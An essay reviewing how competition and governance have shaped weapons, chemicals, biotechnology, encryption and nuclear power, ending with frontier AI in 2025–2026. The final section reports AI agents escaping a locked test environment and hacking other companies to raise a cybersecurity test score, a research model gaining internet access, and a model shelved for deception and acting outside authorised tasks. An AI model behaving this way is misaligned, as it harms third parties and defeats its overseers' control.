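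Cheating was hard to detect because a germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, with the same fermenters, filters and staff in protective suits. A nuclear bomb programme needs a stock of rare material that inspectors can weigh, but a few surviving bacteria can replace a destroyed stock in days. Member states spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defence research. Supporters thought some inspection would be better than none, which seems right for a programme as big as Biopreparat, but probably not for a small one.

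No army has openly used biological weapons since the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States ended its programme. The Soviet Union, however, kept developing the technology for at least fifteen years after promising to stop. The ban therefore probably did more to prevent the use of biological weapons than to eliminate them. Even so, it is hard to tell how much of that restraint came from the law and how much from the weapons' defects, since the Soviet Union had stockpiles and never used them against the United States.

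### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states own it. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks in the Second World War and didn't use them against one another on the battlefield, mainly because each feared retaliation. Countries that couldn't retaliate had less protection. Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks on Iran during the war, but other governments did little because many preferred Iraq to win.

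The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans possession. Its members declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They declared about 72,000 tonnes, most of it held by Russia and the United States. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

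The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved the most complete physical disarmament of any treaty, but the weapons had little military value to the states that gave them up. Modern armies have masks, suits and detectors, so gas slows prepared troops more than it kills them. Old shells also leak, which makes them expensive to store. The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, also had nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

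Gas remains useful against people without masks. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. Syria then handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 Syrian government forces used sarin again, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators also blamed them for several attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no country can ban outright. In 2018, a few months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all its declared stocks, Russian agents tried to kill a former spy in the English city of Salisbury with a type of nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

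Inspectors can confirm that a declared chemical weapon has been destroyed, but they can't easily prove that a country has declared all its weapons. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of another, yet none did in the convention's first 25 years. Cheating is therefore easy to detect when a country makes enough for a major war, but hard to detect when it makes only enough for a murder. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of the main agreements, concludes that the conventions on chemical and biological weapons have both been effective in curbing spread and use. The evidence for this is stronger for chemical weapons, because outside inspectors watched the stockpiles being destroyed.

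### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could burn the retina of a soldier a kilometre or more away. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban before anyone had deployed such weapons widely. The United States resisted at first, but in 1995 it changed its policy, and the Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that was close to production. That October, states agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese state company had exhibited one for sale the same year, but it seems to have made only a few dozen before stopping.

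Governments seem to have avoided the Collingridge dilemma here, since they foresaw the harm and acted before change became difficult. But this harm was unusually easy to foresee. Anyone could imagine thousands of young veterans coming home blind, including generals, who could imagine it happening to their own soldiers.

Blinding lasers had modest military value, because an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The ban also lets armies use lasers for nearly everything else, including rangefinding, dazzling people temporarily, and destroying drones or missiles, even if these uses blind somebody by accident. Governance changed the form of laser weapons and kept one type from spreading, but it didn't stop their development.

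The ban has no inspectors, so a laboratory could build a blinding laser in secret. A dazzling laser can also blind at close range or higher power. Widespread use would be hard to hide, though, because army doctors would see the same retinal burns in many patients. Detection after use may be enough for a weapon that is only worth having in large numbers, but it would not be enough for one that could win a war on the first day.

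### Weapons left on the drawing board

All four of these weapons reached at least a prototype, so they may give too gloomy a picture of weapons control. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas argues that the historical record also tends to leave out weapons that nobody finished. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

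Most of these abandoned weapons are weak evidence of restraint, because they may have had little military use. It's hard to say, for example, what an army would do with Teller's bomb that it couldn't do with ordinary bombs. Maas replies that hindsight makes this explanation too easy, because when a state abandons a weapon over safety risks or treaty commitments, people later assume that the weapon would never have worked.

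One of his examples is the nuclear-powered cruise missile, which could have flown for days while leaking radiation over whatever lay beneath it. The United States tested engines for one in the early 1960s but cancelled the project in 1964, largely because ballistic missiles did the same job faster and nothing could shoot them down. Russia has since complicated the example by developing its own, the Burevestnik, which flew a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. Kristensen and Korda think the missile, which has had several catastrophic failures, is probably several years from deployment.

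Vladimir Putin presented the missile in 2018 as a way around American missile defences, and blamed the United States for leaving the treaty that had restricted those defences since 1972. If that was his real motive, the treaty had removed much of the reason to build the missile for thirty years, without mentioning it. That would weaken the case a determinist could make that the weapon merely arrived sixty years late.

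## Attempts to govern civilian technologies

Civilian technologies should be easier to govern than weapons, because falling behind in them is less likely to expose a country to invasion. But a firm that gives up a profitable product can still lose its customers to one that doesn't, and an industry that faces strict rules at home may move abroad. Governments have phased out a class of useful chemicals almost everywhere, but the United States failed to keep strong encryption inside its borders.

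### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that are nonflammable and not poisonous to people. By the 1970s companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean microchips. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and break down ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

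Early rules on CFCs covered only the uses that were easy to replace. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where a simple pump could do the same job. Producers looked for substitutes for the harder uses but gave up around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much and saw no sign that governments would require them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban.

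The 1987 Montreal Protocol appears to have increased research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compares American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes with those that mention other chemicals with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to that group, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% after 1987 and articles by 500%. A different statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. These results count against the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were already available. If that explanation were true, the treaty would be weak evidence that governance can steer technology.

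Patents on the substitutes climbed gradually over several years after governments signed the treaty, which suggests that firms hadn't already invented them in secret. If they had, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed. Chemists had known about molecules of this kind since the 1930s, but in 1987 nobody knew how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, or how to redesign the equipment that used CFCs. The treaty gave firms a reason to turn them into products. Public alarm about the ozone hole may explain some of the increase, but patents rose about as much for substitutes that don't appear in consumer goods.

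To limit leakage, members also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and threatened to refuse goods made with CFCs. Suppose a country saves $5 billion a year by staying out and using cheap CFCs, but loses $100 million in trade for each member that refuses its goods. With 20 members, it loses only $2 billion, so it stays out. Once there are 60 members, it would lose $6 billion, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

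CFC producers had commercial reasons to support international limits. DuPont, the largest, came out in favour of them in 1986. Under an American law alone, it would have lost customers to European rivals. A treaty bound those rivals too, and created a market for more expensive substitutes that only a few firms could make.

CFC production fell by more than 80% within a decade. The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. It expects the ozone layer to recover by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. Weather can make a single year look much worse. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes that year's hole to an unusually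 large polar vortex, but quotes a NASA scientist who thinks it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been at their peak level.

Atmospheric measurements tend to reveal cheating on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other teams traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. A legal exemption may now do more damage than cheating. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, and more of these chemicals leak than its negotiators assumed. According to MIT, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

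In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world that never regulated CFCs. By the 2060s most of the ozone was gone, and NASA puts the increase in DNA-damaging ultraviolet light at more than 500%. The simulation assumes that CFC production keeps growing regardless of the harm to people, so it is better evidence of how dangerous the chemicals were than of what governments would have done. Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would probably have acted later and less uniformly, after much more damage.

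### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work.

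The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976. The guidelines required moderately risky experiments to use special ventilation or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and prohibited a few others.

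Several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory in 1978 because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for the human gene, and its attempt there failed. Its rivals, including the new company Genentech, had chosen to build the gene chemically, which faced much lighter rules. They succeeded that summer. The guidelines therefore influenced which method scientists used, but they didn't keep the new insulin from reaching the market in 1982.

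The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s they exempted most experiments. Nobody had fallen ill, and researchers who tested the danger by putting a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria had found that mice were much less likely to catch the virus from those bacteria than from exposure to the virus itself.

Without the moratorium, the same technology would probably have arrived a few months earlier, with less careful early experiments. We can't tell whether the pause prevented an accident. The moratorium held partly because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most relied on the same public funders. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) uses this case, among others, to argue for flexible rules and for involving industry. Asilomar supports the argument for flexibility, but it is poor evidence for involving industry,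 because hardly any biotechnology industry existed in 1975.

### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries soon banned reproductive cloning of humans, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning of humans, although its drug regulator claims authority over any attempt.

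Safety concerns alone would have discouraged most doctors from cloning humans. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. But cloning other mammals is now an ordinary business, and an American company will clone a pet dog for about $50,000. In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won one of the sport's biggest tournaments riding six clones of the same mare. Some people would surely have paid for a cloned child if clinics had been free to offer one, so law and disgust have probably prevented at least a few.

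The cloning of polo ponies also supports the claim by Barnett and colleagues that the benefits of human cloning would come too slowly to test anyone's restraint. A cloned horse is ready for top-level polo in several years. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait about 25 years, and the clone might not become a physicist.

Editing the genes of an embryo raises a similar problem, since the child will pass the changes on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. A third edited child was born the next year. Clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the father's sperm, so the editing exposed the children to risk for very little benefit. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

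China already had rules against implanting edited embryos when He Jiankui did it, so the rules failed once. But although the method was cheap and widely known, nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the years immediately after his arrest. Interest has since returned. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio had similar ambitions. American law prevents the drug regulator from considering a trial, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not go ahead until research shows that editing is safe.

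Three professional societies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025. Support for it may rest mainly on parents having an alternative, since most couples can have several embryos tested and choose one without a particular disease gene. Editing would offer more if it could safely raise intelligence or prevent common diseases, but both depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect.

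### Encryption

The United States treated encryption as a weapon and controlled its export throughout the Cold War. The policy worked reasonably well while encryption required special machines, which customs officers could find. By the early 1990s, anybody with a computer could encrypt data using software, and businesses wanted to use encryption to protect credit card numbers on the internet.

American exporters could generally sell only weak encryption. Netscape's international web browser, for instance, used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Netscape's American customers could use 128-bit keys. At the same speed, he would have needed over a hundred billion trillion years to find one.

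The government also tried to change the form of encryption by proposing the Clipper Chip in 1993, which would have strongly encrypted telephone calls but let government agencies keep a copy of every key. The researcher Matt Blaze soon found a way to use the chip while disabling the government's access, and almost no one outside the government bought it.

Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad within days of its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. The US export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 his company published a later version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages into a computer. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

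The export controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary users abroad by several years, but could not have delayed it much longer. They also left websites vulnerable. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make about a third of encrypted websites use the old, weak export-grade keys, because nobody had removed them.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by two of the Mechanize founders, describes a similar failure in the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Samuel Slater sailed to America in 1789 anyway, having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning machine. Foreigners had no reason to help Britain or the United States keep something useful from them, whereas countries that gave something up under the Montreal Protocol would share in the benefit.

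### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses nuclear power as its main example of regulation stopping progress in one industry while progress continued elsewhere.

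Until about 1970, nuclear reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them. New safety rules and local opposition then made construction slower and more expensive. Companies built fewer reactors, so they also had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, whereas solar panels got cheaper as production grew. Regulators had little reason to ease the rules, since people would blame them for an accident but not credit them for a power station that ran well.

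AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight. That probably overstates the effect of regulation. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) found that expenses other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after 1973, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

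France made the opposite choice in response to the same oil crisis. In 1974 its government launched a nuclear programme that eventually gave the country more than 50 reactors, built to a few standard designs by one state-owned utility. They now supply around two thirds of its electricity. South Korea started later, also repeated its designs, and gets about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that construction costs in South Korea roughly halved between the early 1970s and 2008, although critics point out that the figures come from the Korean utility.

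The contrast shows that the technology didn't have to stall. It also fits the argument from substitutes, because America had plenty of coal and gas while France and South Korea had little of either. But Italy had little too, and it closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. It has relied on imported gas and electricity ever since, including electricity from French reactors. So a country can refuse a technology even when the substitutes are expensive, although it has to keep paying for them.

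Nuclear innovation didn't simply move abroad either. AI Impacts notes that the experimental reactors China has recently built follow American and German designs from the 1960s. It argues that regulation can more easily prevent an invention than stop it from spreading, because the few places that produce most innovations are hard to recreate. One industry is thin evidence for such a general claim, but the claim does explain why American policy failed to hold back encryption, even though American regulation may have held back nuclear technology as a side effect.

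### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down. In principle, scientists could build a whole mirror-image bacterium.

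In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards building mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* that nobody should build them. The molecules of such bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It could still live on nutrients that have no mirror-image form, and nobody would know how to remove it once it had spread. The group thought building one was at least a decade away.

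Scientists recommended that research on mirror-image molecules continue but that funders refuse to support work aimed at a mirror organism. Governance has about as good a chance here as the Collingridge dilemma allows, because scientists have foreseen a specific harm, no company sells mirror organisms, and chemists can make the useful molecules without them. Deciding which research to refuse is difficult. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much cheaper, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. It is too early to count this as a success, because researchers have had to give up very little so far.

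### The cases compared

The table sets these cases beside the weapons. Its entries are rough judgements, and some change over time.

| Technology | Size and speed of the advantage | Substitutes | Who could build it | Could others see cheating? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Huge, immediate | An ally's protection, for some states | Dozens of states | Often, before the first bomb | Nine states have them |
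| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Rarely | No open use, but a vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Small against equipped troops | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Most industrial states | Large stocks, yes | Declared stocks destroyed, occasional use |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Ordinary guns | Several states | After use | Hardly any built |
| CFCs | Moderate, immediate | Unfinished in 1987 | A few dozen companies | Yes, in the air | Almost eliminated |
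| Recombinant DNA | Large, within years | Few | Dozens of laboratories | Usually | Short pause, then safer methods |
| Human cloning | Small, after decades | Other fertility treatment | Dozens of laboratories | Only if a child is found | No credible case |
| Edited embryos | Small so far, after decades | Embryo testing | Hundreds of laboratories | Only if a child is found | Three known children |
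| Strong encryption | Large, immediate | None | Anyone with a computer | Hardly ever | Spread worldwide |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, after about a decade | Coal and gas | Dozens of states | Always | Stalled in America, built in France and South Korea |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain, after a decade or more | Mirror-image molecules | Nobody yet | Unclear | Not built |

Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies with cheap substitutes are easy to constrain, and that attempts to prevent technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage fail. The cases in the table mostly fit this view. Nuclear weapons and strong encryption offered the largest immediate advantages and had the poorest substitutes, and both exist. Most of the successes involve technologies that people could do without or would have to wait decades to benefit from.

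However, these are only two cases. *Explosive growth from AI automation* itself describes the record as sparse, since hardly any past technology could have multiplied output tenfold, so the rule has survived partly because there have been few chances to test it.

CFCs are the hardest case for the substitutes test. In 1981, the test would have classed them as a technology without good substitutes, based on the claims of the companies that made them. Ten years later, it would have given the opposite result, because the Montreal Protocol had made substitutes worth developing. A technology may therefore lack substitutes only because nobody has yet had a reason to look for them. But governments can't count on regulation to produce substitutes, since no amount of it would have produced one for encryption.

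Having a substitute for a weapon also does not guarantee that efforts to control it will succeed. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme even though it had nuclear weapons. The superpowers could also do without chemical weapons, but control of those went much further. A likely reason is that inspectors could see and count the stocks, which suggests that visibility matters even when substitutes are equally good.

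The number of people who can build a technology also affects how well it can be governed. Encryption shows this unusually clearly because it was always valuable in war and the United States applied much the same law to it for decades. The law was reasonably effective when a few firms made encryption machines, but it failed once anybody could copy an encryption program. The need for secrecy had changed much less than the number of people who could supply it.

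AI Impacts offers two further cases that look like counterexamples. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster than any other method allows. They might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have saved many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Medical ethics boards and custom impeded these trials, and the first Covid challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

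The second is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. For years, a norm among a small group of scientists kept researchers from discussing the idea much. The norm broke down quickly after the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen ignored it in a climate journal in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

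The main weakness of these examples, as the group acknowledges, is that the benefits would have gone to the public rather than to whoever took the risk. Pfizer would have sold its vaccines either way. Competition rewards firms and states for benefits they can capture, so a theory based on competition doesn't predict that anyone will pursue a technology merely because it would be good for the world. But a government could have captured some of the benefit by reopening its economy a month before its neighbours, and none did. This is at least some evidence against the view that states always seize a quick advantage.

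### About 160 cases of restraint

Eleven cases can't settle much, and Maas's collection is the largest attempt to find more. Maas calls its roughly 160 entries candidates, many of which still need investigation. His essay for Verfassungsblog sorts examples by the apparent reason for delay or restraint:

- Nobody saw the opportunity. Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
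- Inventors misunderstood the law. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- A government decided against it. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years.
- Officials quarrelled. Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early force of intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices had absorbed the money and equipment. Computers suited to other methods may have held back neural networks by decades.

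Only some of these cases involve governance. The flying shuttle could have been invented earlier, but nobody thought of it. Missed opportunities like this show that technologies don't always appear once they are possible, which counts against premise 2 of the Mechanize argument, but they don't show that anyone steered technology. The sawmills are more useful here because they suggest that a law can deter investment even when people only imagine it exists.

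Critics object that many of the abandoned technologies were unattractive anyway. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to American buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. But heavy batteries that didn't hold a charge for long were reason enough to prefer petrol for touring. The United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Maas credits treaties with ending the American programme to make rain over Vietnam, but the flights stopped in 1972, five years before countries signed the treaty against such methods.

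The objection that these technologies were unattractive anyway is right about many cases, but it doesn't explain the whole list. "Unattractive" often means too expensive, too risky or bad for a country's reputation, and governments influence all three. American utilities found nuclear power unattractive in 1985 partly because of regulations. A fair test would be based on what people expected the technology to deliver before anyone restricted it. Maas thinks the records show genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in some cases, but most entries haven't had the archival research needed to confirm this.

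He also identifies three conditions that seem to have helped when a country or company held back on its own: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. Encryption met none of these conditions. Mirror bacteria meet the first only in part, because the path to them is long but could yield profitable mirror-image drugs.

### Which cases get remembered

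The lists people use to argue about restraint underrepresent its successes and overrepresent its failures. Arms control failures leave visible damage, so they are easier to notice than technologies that nobody built, which leave few traces. Successful control can also look unnecessary afterwards. Few people now worry about the ozone layer, for example, so it is easy to think the danger was exaggerated. The record therefore probably contains more restraint than most people remember.

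Studies that collect cases of restraint have the opposite problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works. Even if all 160 of Maas's cases were genuine, the success rate would be 80% if people had tried to hold back 200 technologies and 1% if they had tried to hold back 16,000, and nobody knows which total is closer to the truth.

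Some apparent successes are failures that nobody has discovered yet. A list of successes drawn up in 1985 might well have included the ban on biological weapons in the Soviet Union, which was secretly developing them. Other successes haven't lasted long enough to judge. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which is weak evidence about whether a ban could last for a thousand.

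Writers who want lessons for AI tend to choose famous cases, which adds another bias. RAND, the American research organisation, picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. All four became important and well known, so a sample like this leaves out technologies that died early. A better method would be to take every proposal to restrict a technology that was introduced in, say, the US Congress or the British Parliament in 1975 and follow each one for fifty years. The sample would then include both failures and successes, including little-known ones.

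## What competition and governance did to frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

People can watch competition and governance shape frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, before the outcome is known. In 2025 and 2026, a few American companies raced against one another and against several Chinese companies, under rules that applied to some of them some of the time.

### The pressure not to slow down alone

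On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signers included the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company.

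This is what the race models predict. Still, signing required little sacrifice, and people who profit from a race have a reason to blame it on their rivals. The companies' finances are better evidence. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who argued in June that a company recovers much of what it spent on a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 19-day delay takes up about a sixth of it.

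The argument about pace became more urgent on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training.

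Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for a slowdown on 12 September. He was worried by the break-in and by how much AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
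2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same day. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. Hassabis had already proposed an industry body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Musk expected companies to withhold finished systems from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

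### Why the governments refused

The US government had in effect answered before Amodei published. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, “We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause.” Later that month, President Trump gave nearly the opposite reason, saying he hadn't wanted to do much with China “because we're leading” (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

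In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead lets a team take more safety precautions. Amodei reasons the same way and thinks the United States can slow down somewhat without losing first place. If a government treats both a lead and the risk of falling behind as reasons to go faster, competition alone can't explain its choice.

China didn't welcome the proposal either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. This was partly because Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with one for tighter limits on China's access to chips. But Chinese officials do have some concern about the danger. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that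 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

American competition law adds to the pressure. Companies that agree to release products more slowly may break it, because cartels also work by agreeing to supply less. Amodei asked for an exemption. Altman replied that companies could start without one, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The US government could remove this obstacle without China's help.

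### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

Some companies resisted rules while their leaders asked for restraint. Alex Bores, a New York legislator cited by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed out of a second $25 million donation to a political fund for the AI industry, according to a New York Times report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

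Anthropic's record is mixed too. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to change it. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five parts, including independent audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

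Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulations change what is profitable. But he doubts that Amodei should set the pace, since Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic. That is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the risk.

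### Withdrawals and pauses

The American government's most forceful action came before any of these appeals. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Testing was officially voluntary throughout, but a Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

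In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira welcomed the withdrawal, even though he thought the government had handled it like a "clown show". He valued the precedent because it showed that a government could halt an AI model. He is right about that, but a withdrawal controls who can use a model without stopping the company from building the next one or rivals from taking its customers.

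OpenAI paused some of its own work twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and held up its model GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express. The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This pause also changed how OpenAI develops AI. The company now trains its most capable models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

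Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done badly in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying inside authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. So the decision kept one model from the public but delayed the next release by only about a month.

No law forced OpenAI to do any of this, and it was in a close race with Anthropic. But a model that hacks other companies is a legal risk and a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be cautious, even if determinists might have expected it to carry on. This resembles the part of Han and colleagues' model where setbacks are so likely that developers are careful without a regulator. A model that customers love and that endangers only strangers would be a much harder test of whether developers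 are careful voluntarily.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord he called "morally binding" with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, and Brockman of OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments, which are to monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it.

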